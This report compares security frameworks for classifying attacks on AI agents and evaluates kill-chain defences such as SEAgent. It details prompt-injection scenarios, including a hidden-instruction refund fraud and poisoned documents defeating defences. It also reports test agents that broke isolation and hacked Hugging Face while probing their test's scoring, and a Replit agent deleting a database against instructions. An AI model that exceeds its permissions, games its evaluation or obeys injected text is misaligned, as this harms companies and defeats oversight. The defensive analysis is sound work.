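In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without an attacker having sent them. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities.

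METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

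For Hugging Face, the break-in fits Initial Access, and a search for information about the scoring program would fall under Discovery or Collection. OpenAI's role is harder to classify. The agents reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's test systems, which resembles pivoting, but nobody had compromised the agents first. Calling this lateral movement would also stretch ATT&CK's definition, because the two companies do not share a network.

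No outside attacker was sending commands through the message board and no compromised agent was receiving them, although an investigator who found the board might take it for a command-and-control channel. ATT&CK has no tactic for coordination among intruders because it treats a group of people working together as one adversary. That description fits the 1,200 agents poorly, since about 500 of them did not take part.

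### Who the adversary is

MITRE defines a tactic as an adversary's goal. In an ordinary intrusion, the same people set the overall goal, choose the targets and decide on each step. In these four cases, an agent made some or all of those decisions.

| Case | Who set the overall goal | Who chose the targets | Who chose the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | The operators | The operators chose organisations, and Claude Code identified valuable systems inside them | Mostly Claude Code |
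| Mexican breach | The attacker | The attacker, though the AI identified the utility's control systems | The attacker and the AI |
| Adaptive worm | The researchers | The worm, within the test network | The worm |
| Hugging Face incident | OpenAI set a test, and the agents pursued a goal outside it | The agents | The agents |

The first three cases have a human adversary, or researchers acting as one, so tactics apply to them fairly easily. An attacker who tells an agent to steal data is responsible for that goal even if the agent chooses how to pursue it. Nobody had that role in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wanted its agents to carry out an attack, but only inside the test.

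One answer is to treat the agents as the adversary. They were outsiders to Hugging Face, so they fall within Strom and colleagues' limit to external adversaries, and they sought access they had no right to. Analysts normally infer an intruder's immediate goal from its actions, and they can do the same for an agent without deciding whether it is hostile. If a program collects passwords, the label Credential Access applies whatever led to it, just as it would if a criminal had collected them. Hugging Face also had to respond before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents.

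The objection to calling the agents adversaries is that the word usually implies opposing interests. According to METR, the agents were concerned with the test, and nothing in its account suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. Their aims matter little for classifying what they did, but a lot for predicting what they would do next. ATT&CK links techniques to named groups (182 in the October 2026 release), partly so that defenders can prepare for a group's known habits. The agents in a single test have no such history, so their task and the way it was scored would be a better guide to their next move.

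Treating OpenAI as the adversary works less well. OpenAI built the test and ran the agents, so it may be responsible for the damage. But it did not choose Hugging Face as a target, so it had no motive for an investigator to find.

The definition fails more clearly for OpenAI's own security team, because the agents were not external to the company and OpenAI had authorised them to hack within limits. They were more like an employee misusing legitimate access than an intruder.

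Security teams can still use the tactics in such cases if they record the source of the goal separately. A report could list the tactic for each action, who set the task, who chose the target and whether a person approved the step. This would capture much of what Guru and colleagues find missing from ATT&CK without adding a new technique for every way an agent might act alone. For the clerk's agent that found an administrator's password and used it to finish a job, the entry would be Credential Access with no attacker identified. The company would then know to examine the task it had given the agent as well as look for an intruder.

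## What the frameworks cover and what they miss

A security team that files an agent's actions under a framework's categories needs to know which attacks the framework leaves out. Coverage is the share of known or plausible attacks for which a framework has a category. Companies have long used ATT&CK to look for gaps in their own defences. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of 325 large and medium-sized enterprises in the UK, the US and Australia, in which 81 per cent of enterprises used ATT&CK and 57 per cent of respondents called it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools.

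Coverage figures can mislead because a framework may include a category that is too imprecise for detecting an attack or testing for it. ATLAS lists phishing under Lateral Movement, so a company that filters phishing emails could count that tactic as covered while having no defence against a hijacked agent that opens the file server. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) also measures coverage by tactic. It matches the layers of a proposed defence to the ATLAS tactics and concludes that the design effectively addresses them. But a match for every tactic does not show that the defence would stop any particular technique.

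A tester needs to know which event to reproduce, and a defender needs to know what record it leaves. The definition of privilege escalation in He et al. meets both needs, because software can log the change in privilege level it describes. A list of what an attack requires also helps, and *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) provides one for each route into an agent. Attacks through cloud services require over-broad tokens and can lead to lateral movement, so a company can check whether its tokens are too broad. Attacks between agents require an open message channel and weak authentication.

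### A ranked list, a set of layers and a taxonomy

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is a ranked list of risks. Like some other widely cited frameworks, it is neither a chain nor a matrix. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies the list to a catalogue of publicly disclosed events and sets the minimum evidence for each code. The table paraphrases these rules.

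| Code | Risk | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent's goal or actions |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone abuses delegation, credentials or inherited permissions |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A skill, tool, package, model or update is hostile or altered |
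| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored content affects the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, intercepts, replays or alters a message between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin, for example to other agents |
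| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful action |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role |

Movement between agents can fall under ASI03, ASI07 or ASI08, depending on how it happens. The list has no code for movement itself, and its codes have no order. Of the 451 records that Kumar and colleagues judged within the list's scope, 350 have more than one code. A record with ASI01 and ASI08 shows that an attacker redirected an agent and a fault spread, but not which agents were involved or what happened first.

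The ranking doesn't show how often each risk occurs, either. For OWASP's separate list for language model applications, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the experts' ranking with one based on incidents. Prompt injection is first in the experts' ranking but twelfth by incidents, and persistent memory poisoning falls from fourth to sixteenth. The two rankings agree only weakly, and the uncertainty is wide enough that they may agree no more than they would by chance. The experts aren't necessarily wrong, because incident records miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

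MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in early 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its data, the agent software, the infrastructure and, at the top, the ecosystem where agents interact with users and one another. An analyst lists the threats to each layer and then those that cross layers. This works well for a poisoned document that enters through the data layer and causes a harmful action in the ecosystem layer, but less well for a move from the clerk's agent to a colleague's agent, because both belong to the same layer. The analyst would have to draw the connection between them separately.

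*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach, a taxonomy of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Several entries concern other agents, including prompt injection across agents, introducing a rogue agent, impersonating a trusted one, and "Permission Escalation via Delegation". None of the 19 objectives is lateral movement, so an analyst can record how one agent deceived another, but not that the attacker's immediate goal was to reach the second agent.

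The numbering is also inconsistent. Technique 1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix, where multi-agent injection appears as two subtechniques under other numbers. Two analysts who agree about an attack could therefore record different codes for it.

Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with its rivals on seven dimensions and rate their own "Yes" on all seven. For multi-agent systems and tools, they rate OWASP "Partial" and ATLAS "No". But by December 2025, MITRE had already added its first set of agent techniques and the Lateral Movement tactic to ATLAS, so "Partial" would have been fairer for ATLAS too.

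### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) made a much more detailed comparison for Crew Scaler, a small organisation responding to a US government request for information. They began with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then had a generative AI model examine each component for threats and explain why each threat differed from those already known for single models. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. One reviewer, certified by NVIDIA in agentic AI, checked whether they were plausible and distinct. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories.

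Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. They don't describe an independent second scoring. The frameworks range from ATLAS and the OWASP agentic list to government guidelines on responsible AI, some of which were never meant to catalogue attacks.

They count an item as covered if it scores at least 2. If *n*(*t*) is the number of items that score at least *t*, coverage is

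*C*(*t*) = *n*(*t*) / 193

and the choice of *t* makes a large difference. The last column of the table uses *t* = 3. For the second and third frameworks, it is calculated from their other published figures.

| Framework | Score of 2 or 3 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic list | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model and set of controls for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
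| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

Coverage by the other frameworks ranges from 50.8 per cent, for guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, down to 6.2 per cent. At the stricter threshold, even the OWASP list covers only 28 of the 193 items, and ATLAS rises from fourth place to second. Most of the coverage reported in the study is therefore indirect guidance, which may be too general to test against.

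The results by type of threat are more useful for movement between agents.

| Threat category | Items | Best framework | Its mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | Defense Department toolkit | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, Defense Department toolkit and ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
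| Non-determinism | 34 | Defense Department toolkit | 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 |

Trust exploitation, which includes self-replicating prompts, is the category closest to spread between agents. ATLAS scores highest in it, although the 16 frameworks together average only 1.369. ATLAS has a lower total than OWASP partly because it averages about 1.2, close to the minimum, across the 68 items on data leakage and non-determinism (a model's tendency to respond differently to the same input). A company worried mainly about movement between agents should therefore not choose a framework by its overall score.

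According to the abstract, no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. This contradicts OWASP's 65.3 per cent, because a framework that covers 65.3 per cent of all items must cover at least that share of some category. The claim may be a garbled version of a different result, that no category's mean across the 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as the point where most frameworks give meaningful guidance.

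The threat list is a weaker foundation than its length suggests. Every item counts equally, so the 34 items on non-determinism have almost five times the weight of the seven on injection, the usual starting point for attacks on agents. Several threats concern particular NVIDIA products or the way a system divides its computing costs. Every framework scored 1 on five items, including "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a leftover category that no framework could address specifically. An AI model proposed the items and one expert accepted them, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the items aren't confirmed vulnerabilities.

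Some items identify concrete problems that a tester could reproduce. For example, an approval screen may describe an action as "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a production database directly. The screen may also show only the first agent's intention and leave out the payment that a second agent will make as a result.

The study also compares frameworks of different ages, using the spring 2025 release of ATLAS but the OWASP list from December 2025. MITRE has since added the Lateral Movement tactic and most of its techniques for agents, so the 52.8 per cent figure is out of date and probably too low. Yet even without that tactic, ATLAS scored best for trust exploitation, while Cisco rated a later version "No" on multi-agent systems. These differences suggest that coverage scores depend heavily on what the scorer accepts as a match.

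### One incident in four frameworks

Suppose a company has a support agent that answers customers' tickets and a finance agent that pays refunds. The support agent can't make payments, but it can send refund requests to the finance agent, which pays amounts under $1,000 without human approval. An outsider submits a ticket with hidden instructions. The support agent follows them and requests a $900 refund to the outsider's account, and the finance agent pays it.

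The table lists this incident's codes in each framework. The ATLAS entries follow the July 2026 release, and the OWASP codes follow Kumar and colleagues' rules.

| Event | Promptware chain | ATLAS | ATT&CK | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives | No stage yet | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (Initial Access) | No close match | No code |
| The support agent reads the ticket and follows the instructions | Initial access | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (Execution) | No close match | ASI01 |
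| The support agent requests the refund | Lateral movement | AI Agent Tool Invocation (Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation) | Internal Spearphishing, loosely (Lateral Movement) | ASI03, ASI08 |
| The finance agent pays | Actions on objective | AI Agent Tool Invocation (Execution) and Financial Harm (Impact) | Financial Theft (Impact) | ASI02 |

The frameworks place the start of the attack at different points. An analyst using ATLAS can date it to the ticket's arrival, while the promptware chain begins only when the support agent reads the ticket. If a week passes between the two, a defender could remove the ticket during that week.

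The frameworks differ most in how they classify the refund request. In the promptware chain, it is lateral movement between agents. ATLAS also has a lateral movement tactic, but the entry would look the same if the support agent had opened a database. In ATT&CK, the request is lateral movement if the finance agent counts as a separate system. An analyst using OWASP would record abused delegation and a spreading fault, but not lateral movement itself.

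It is equally unclear whether the attacker gained privileges. Getting a more privileged agent to act counts as privilege escalation in the ordinary sense, but not in the promptware chain. Under He and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how the software labelled the request when it reached the finance agent. OWASP's ASI03 covers both identity and privilege, so that label alone doesn't show whether the attacker gained privileges.

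The payment is the easiest event to classify because theft of money predates AI agents and ATT&CK already has a technique for it. OWASP's code describes how the loss happened, through a legitimate tool, but not the loss itself.

Small changes to the incident would change the codes. ASI09 would apply if a member of staff had approved the refund after reading the support agent's misleading summary. ASI07 would apply if the attacker had altered a message on its way to the finance agent, but the support agent wrote the request itself.

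*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the steps specific to AI and ATT&CK for the surrounding steps. For this incident, the first three rows would come from ATLAS and the payment from ATT&CK. Together they cover every event, but the team would still have to record that the request went from the support agent to the finance agent.

### Would two analysts choose the same codes?

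No published study appears to have tested whether two analysts working independently would code the same agent incident the same way in any of these frameworks. Without such a test, differences between two reports may come from the analysts rather than the attacks. For example, Anthropic recorded lateral movement techniques for the 2025 espionage campaign and MITRE did not, although they also worked from different evidence.

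Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 records in their registry, but that person could see the existing labels. They report no measure of agreement because a reviewer who sees a label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. Rules also assigned many of the OWASP codes automatically, including all the codes on 175 records.

*Agents of Chaos*, a review of malicious attacks on agent systems, has better data. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two people independently extracted attacks from the material under review and assigned each to a class. They used the review's own classes, not those of ATLAS or OWASP, so the result only suggests how analysts might do with the established frameworks. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

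κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coders agreed on the main class for 78.62 per cent of the 159 attacks they could compare, with a kappa of 0.75. They agreed in only 40.91 per cent of cases (a kappa of 0.37) on which part of a system should enforce a safeguard.

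Those figures leave out disagreement about what counts as an attack. One coder found 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks were found by both. They classified about 125 of these identically, or 34 per cent of the 367. Some of the mismatches arose because one coder split an attack that the other counted as one. Analysts coding an incident have the same difficulty when they decide whether the refund request and the payment are one event or two.

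The same review shows why raw agreement isn't enough. For one field, the coders agreed 98.98 per cent of the time, but kappa was close to zero because nearly every entry had the same value. The promptware paper's privilege escalation column, which has an entry for nearly every case, could produce a similar result, because two coders who always wrote something there would agree without showing that they understood the category.

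For ordinary intrusions, *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.67 between two researchers who judged whether existing ATT&CK labels were correct. This measure counts a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement. Checking existing labels is easier than choosing them from a log, so agreement on agent incidents would probably be lower, at least until the frameworks have clearer rules for events such as one agent's request to another.

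### Five proposed gaps

Critics of the frameworks often point to the same omissions. For each one, the table lists the nearest categories and shows how far the gap has closed.

| Proposed gap | Nearest categories | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains | OWASP ASI03, and Cisco's Permission Escalation via Delegation | Partly filled |
| Orchestrator takeover | OWASP ASI01, and lateral movement between agents in the promptware chain | No category of its own |
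| Shared memory | ATLAS's techniques for context poisoning, and OWASP ASI06 | Filled, except for movement |
| Links between organisations | ATT&CK's Trusted Relationship, OWASP ASI04 and ASI07, and Cisco's techniques for protocol manipulation | Mostly open |
| Harm from individually permitted steps | OWASP ASI02, and ATLAS's AI Agent Tool Invocation | Named, but hard to test |

A code for abused delegation doesn't record the chain of agents involved. If the support agent had gone through a third agent, the incident would still be ASI03, but the investigator would have two handovers to reconstruct. Nguyen and colleagues describe systems in which the final service receives only the identity of the shared software, so the names of the agents along the way are lost. A more precise category could require analysts to record who began the task and each agent that passed it on, although it couldn't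 restore missing evidence.

Orchestrator takeover may not need a separate category. An attacker can hijack an orchestrator with the same hostile text used against any other agent, but the number of agents that will then follow its instructions differs. A field for the compromised agent's role would capture that difference. Without one, hijacking an orchestrator that directs 50 agents gets the same OWASP code as hijacking an agent that only summarises emails.

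MITRE, OWASP and Cisco's taxonomy all cover poisoned memory. The remaining issue is how to classify it, because MITRE lists these techniques under Persistence even when a poisoned note reaches a second agent.

The gap between organisations is harder to close. Cisco's taxonomy includes agents that exaggerate their abilities and replayed messages, and OWASP's list includes tampered messages and hostile components. None of these fits an authentic request from an honest supplier whose agent has read a hostile document. MITRE's Trusted Relationship technique comes closest, but it describes intruders who misuse a supplier's access. The supplier and its customer would also each hold only part of the record, so neither could classify the whole incident alone.

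ASI02 in OWASP's list explicitly covers the unsafe use of a tool within the agent's permissions. But the harm may come from combining several uses, as when the clerk's agent reads a contract and then emails it to a stranger. To test for this, a company needs to specify which sequences a task allows, and no general framework can do that for it. Anthropic similarly criticized ATT&CK for categorizing every action but not the links between them.

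### Threats with a category but few tests

A framework may name a threat that researchers have hardly tested. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and examines the 22 that carried out attacks and released material such as code or test cases. Most of that evidence concerns prompts, memory and tools in single-agent systems. Complex multi-agent attacks and long-running attacks receive less attention. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the studies they selected, and a study without public material may still have tested such attacks.

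Kumar and colleagues found a similar imbalance in InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 tests for indirect prompt injection. They sorted the tests by which of the 12 kinds of system in their registry each resembles, and all of them fell into three: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. None represents a multi-agent system, a memory store or an MCP server. A company whose agents pass every InjecAgent test has therefore learned little about the refund request.

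The registry also includes many failures without an attacker. Its detailed counts list 81 records in which a generative AI agent took the harmful action and a real person or organisation suffered the consequences, and 34 of those had no adversary. The share doesn't measure how often such failures happen, because the registry contains only disclosed events and its creators work for a company that sells security products for agents. But it is large enough to matter, because kill chains and attack matrices assume an adversary, and all of InjecAgent's tests involve planted instructions. Neither the frameworks nor the tests would have prepared a company for the coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly not to make changes.

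## Whether breaking the chain works as a defence

In their Lawfare article, Brodt and colleagues argue that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, so companies should assume that attackers will gain initial access and concentrate on breaking the chain later. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can fully prevent prompt injection.
2. Attacks then pass through distinct later stages.
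3. Defenders can observe those stages in time to act.
4. Blocking one stage stops the attack or limits the damage.

### How well injection defences work

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also tells companies to plan for successful injections. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they don't separate instructions from data. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

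His argument gives good reason to expect some failures but doesn't show how often they happen. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three published defences in a simulated smart home, where a guest tried to make the owner's agent open the front door or grant access to it.

The SecAlign defence trains a model to resist injected commands, but a guest's command placed after the owner's request still got past it. Ji and colleagues give no success rate for this. IsolateGPT has one model plan the task and a separate model handle each tool, and a tool call outside the plan raises an alarm. The attack succeeded when the planning model itself retrieved a poisoned document. In larger tests of that route, 43 to 55 per cent of attacks worked.

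CaMeL fixes the order of tool calls from the user's request alone, before any model reads outside text. In the test, the owner asked the agent to find his daughter's ID in a message and give her access. Text in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, so the agent followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. A poisoned invoice could do the same to the clerk's agent by changing only the account number in a payment the clerk had asked for.

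Ji and colleagues were promoting their own defence, and the SecAlign and CaMeL results each come from a single scenario. The defences still help. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for indirect injection, IsolateGPT reduced the attack success rate from 39 per cent to under 1 per cent. But each defence could still be bypassed, which is enough to justify planning for injections that succeed.

### Attacks with few stages

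The later stages are different events, but an attack can skip most of them. Of the 36 promptware cases, 18 had no persistence, 25 had no lateral movement and 34 had no command and control through prompts. Countermeasures aimed at a skipped stage would have had nothing to block.

Some attacks finish within a single run of the model. In NVIDIA's worked example, the model read a poisoned forum post and put internal documents into its reply. A defender could have filtered the post beforehand or checked the reply afterwards, but had no step in between to interrupt.

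Most of the cases are demonstrations, so they may understate how much real attackers would do. A researcher can stop after proving a weakness, while a criminal may want to stay in the system for months. Even so, a company can't count on an attacker going through the persistence or command-and-control stages.

### Time to notice an attack

Defenders have often had days to respond to ordinary intrusions. The three emails that Lockheed Martin's team analysed arrived over almost three weeks, so the team could use what it learned from one against the next. The thief who used Drift's tokens exported data for at least ten days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, which left time for an earlier response.

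A hijacked agent may complete an attack in seconds. In tests by Ji and colleagues, an unprotected agent took about 16 seconds on average to complete an ordinary task with three or more tools. A hijacked agent that reads an invoice, opens a contract and emails it also makes three tool calls. The comparison is rough because the tests didn't time attacks, but nobody would have investigated an alert in 16 seconds. Six agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand also warn in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents can outpace human monitoring.

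Defenders have more time to stop an attack stored in a mailbox or in the agent's memory, because they can search both places instead of having to detect the attack as the agent carries it out.

Defenders can also look for attackers' mistakes. The individual steps of a successful attack look like permitted work, but David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their prompts first, so failed tool calls may be an early sign. This should work best for an agent that exists only inside one company, because attackers who target a public product can practise on their own accounts, where the victim never sees the failures.

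Logging enough to find such signs is difficult. David C suggests recording the model's full inputs and outputs as well as its tool calls, but the six agencies caution that such logs become very large and repetitive, making useful information hard to extract. For fast attacks, a company therefore needs software that checks each action before it happens, and can use the logs mainly to investigate afterwards.

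### Countermeasures by stage

Brodt and colleagues reviewed published countermeasures for the promptware chain and rated what each takes to use, install and maintain. The table gives one example per stage, though some countermeasures work at several.

| Stage | Countermeasures | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | Use separate models for the user's request and outside text | Developers must redesign the agent |
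| Privilege escalation | 5 | Train the model to resist known jailbreaks | Developers must retrain it as new ones appear |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | None | None |
| Persistence | 4 | Regularly reset the agent's stored state | The agent loses continuity |
| Command and control | 3 | Filter the text the agent fetches | The filter needs constant updates |
| Lateral movement | 3 | Allow only the tools needed for the current step | Developers must change the agent's design |
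| Actions on objective | 7 | Run the agent's actions in an isolated environment | Some functions stop working |

The Lawfare article recommends "constraining reconnaissance", but the paper gives no method for doing so. This gap may matter little in practice, because only one of the 36 cases included reconnaissance, and an attacker who already knows the application doesn't need it.

The short list of defences against lateral movement matters more. One method compares an agent's output with its input to look for signs of a copied prompt. It can slow a worm after the first infection, but it would miss a support agent that sends a finance agent one false refund request. Another limits the agent's tools at each step, and the last puts an intermediary between the model and sensitive data. Brodt and colleagues classify none of these as prevention, and they conclude that every method strong enough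 to count as prevention makes the agent noticeably less useful.

Their ratings cover cost and the kind of protection, but not how many attacks each method stops, so they can't show how much several layers achieve together. A simple calculation shows what that depends on. If an attack has to pass *k* countermeasures, and countermeasure *i* independently stops a share *d*ᵢ of attempts, the chance of success is:

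*P* = (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₖ)

If three countermeasures each stop 70 per cent of attacks, an attack has a 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, chance of getting past all three. If it skips two of the stages they guard, its chance rises to 30 per cent. An attacker who sends 100 invoices, each facing all three countermeasures, would succeed at least once about 94 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. The countermeasures may not be independent of each other, because when several rely on similar language models, text that misleads one may mislead the others.

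Lockheed Martin's defenders had a further advantage because their attacker reused software and a server address that they had already recorded. An attacker can reword a prompt with almost no effort, so a record of its exact text is soon out of date. A bank account, or a web page used to issue commands, is more useful to record from a blocked attempt because it takes more effort to replace.

### An access control system that follows data

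The strongest measured evidence that blocking a later stage works comes from Ji and colleagues' SEAgent system. It uses mandatory access control, in which software outside the model enforces rules on every action, whatever the model decides.

The system first needs labels for each tool. They record what the tool acts on (local data, outside data or physical objects), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. They also record whether the tool's output is personal and whether anyone has verified that output. Agents and document stores have similar labels.

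During a task, SEAgent draws a graph of where information has gone. It adds an arrow when a tool returns a result to an agent, when an agent calls a tool, and when one agent sends another a message. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with a list of forbidden routes. The main rule against indirect injection blocks a call to tool *B* if the graph contains a path

*A* → … → *B*

where *A* returned unverified outside data, and *B* writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. A similar rule blocks any route from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. This keeps the record of a request's origin that agents otherwise lose when they hand over a task.

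SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each user request. If a later request needs earlier material, SEAgent restores that material along with its origin. This is meant to catch instructions for an agent to wait for the user's next message, as in the calendar attack on Google's assistant.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set of actions that the user's request requires. They concede that nobody usually knows this set in advance. SEAgent instead uses rules about routes, which software can check.

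The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Kumar and colleagues criticised the InjecAgent test set for its narrow range of systems. Ji and colleagues added the tests with poisoned documents.

| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection (AgentDojo) | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Harmful tool call (InjecAgent) | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| Data theft (InjecAgent) | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
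| Poisoned document (extended InjecAgent) | 50–80% | 43–55% through the planning model, 3–6% through a tool's model | 0% |

SEAgent's rules blocked an action about as often as attacks had succeeded against the unprotected agent. For poisoned documents meant to cause physical harm, the rules blocked an action in 79 per cent of cases, and attacks had succeeded in 80 per cent without them. The injections evidently still worked on the model, but SEAgent stopped the actions that followed. This is what Brodt and colleagues' argument predicts, although SEAgent blocked the attacks at the tool call without having to identify a kill-chain stage.

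The evidence on movement between agents is much more limited. Ji and colleagues describe one case, in which a search agent from an outside source asked a smart lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the call because the request had started with an unverified agent.

The zeros also depend on conditions that a company may not meet. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy, which leaves out poisoned MCP servers. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them, but any error they missed could let an attack through. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. The two test sets weren't designed to get around SEAgent's rules, but a real attacker could look for a harmful action that the company had labelled as low sensitivity.

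### What the protection costs

Ji and colleagues used a different test set, API-Bank, to measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks. In one version of the test, which combined each conversation into a single request, the unprotected agent made correct tool calls in 79 per cent of two-tool tasks, compared with 71 per cent for SEAgent and 37 per cent for IsolateGPT. SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool and on those with three or more. IsolateGPT also flagged 18 per cent of the legitimate two-tool tasks as attacks and took more than three times as long as the unprotected agent.

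When the researchers kept the original conversations and switched on SEAgent's memory, correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74 to 50 per cent. The average across all tasks fell only from 73 to 68 per cent, which they call modest, but a company whose agent mostly does two-tool tasks would notice the loss. A later test with several agents ran without the security rules, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt agents that need to cooperate.

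SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks in the single-request version. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms but reopen a route for attackers, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

The clerk's agent has this problem with every invoice. An invoice is unverified outside data and preparing a payment is a sensitive action, so the main rule would block the agent's whole job. The company could have SEAgent require the clerk's approval each time, but if the clerk chose to always allow the pattern, SEAgent would also let through a payment triggered by the next poisoned invoice. A better exception would check the payment details, for example by requiring the account number to match the supplier register. SEAgent's rules can test what an agent sends to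 a tool, but someone has to write such a rule for each kind of task.

In the multi-agent tests, checking the graph took an average of three to six milliseconds, so software can act before the tool call even when a person could not.

### What the allied agencies recommend

The guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partners published in May 2026 groups risks by their source, such as excessive privileges or poor configuration. It groups controls by whether a company is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent, and doesn't organise its advice around a kill chain.

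Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access. By that standard, the clerk's agent should not prepare payments. For agents that a company deploys, the agencies recommend permissions limited to the current task, credentials that expire when it ends, and isolation between high-risk agents. They want a person to approve actions that could do serious harm if they are wrong. The designer or operator should decide which actions those are, because a hijacked agent could otherwise decide that none of them needs approval.

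In one of their examples, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a support agent. The agent checked its permissions only at startup, so it can still use account functions that should need approval for each request. The attacker then moves on to agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would limit the misuse of the support agent, and isolation would make the other agents harder to reach. Neither measure requires the company to know which stage the attack has reached.

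The agencies give attack matrices a supporting role. They recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS for identifying threats to agents, and ATT&CK as part of ordinary security preparation. They warn that OWASP's list for language model applications and ATLAS may miss attacks specific to agents. That warning applied less to ATLAS by May 2026, because MITRE had been adding agent techniques for months.

They also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for harm caused by how components interact, even when no component is faulty. It suits the confused deputy problem, where every service correctly checks a valid token. Companies can also use it for accidents, which kill chains leave out. But the guidance contains no test results and doesn't rank its many recommendations, so a company with limited staff gets little help deciding where to start.

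### Simpler rules for what an agent may combine

Simon Willison calls the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". His warning can serve as a design rule that doesn't refer to kill-chain stages. If a company removes any one of the three from an agent, an injected prompt can't make the agent send private data to an outsider, however well it misleads the model.

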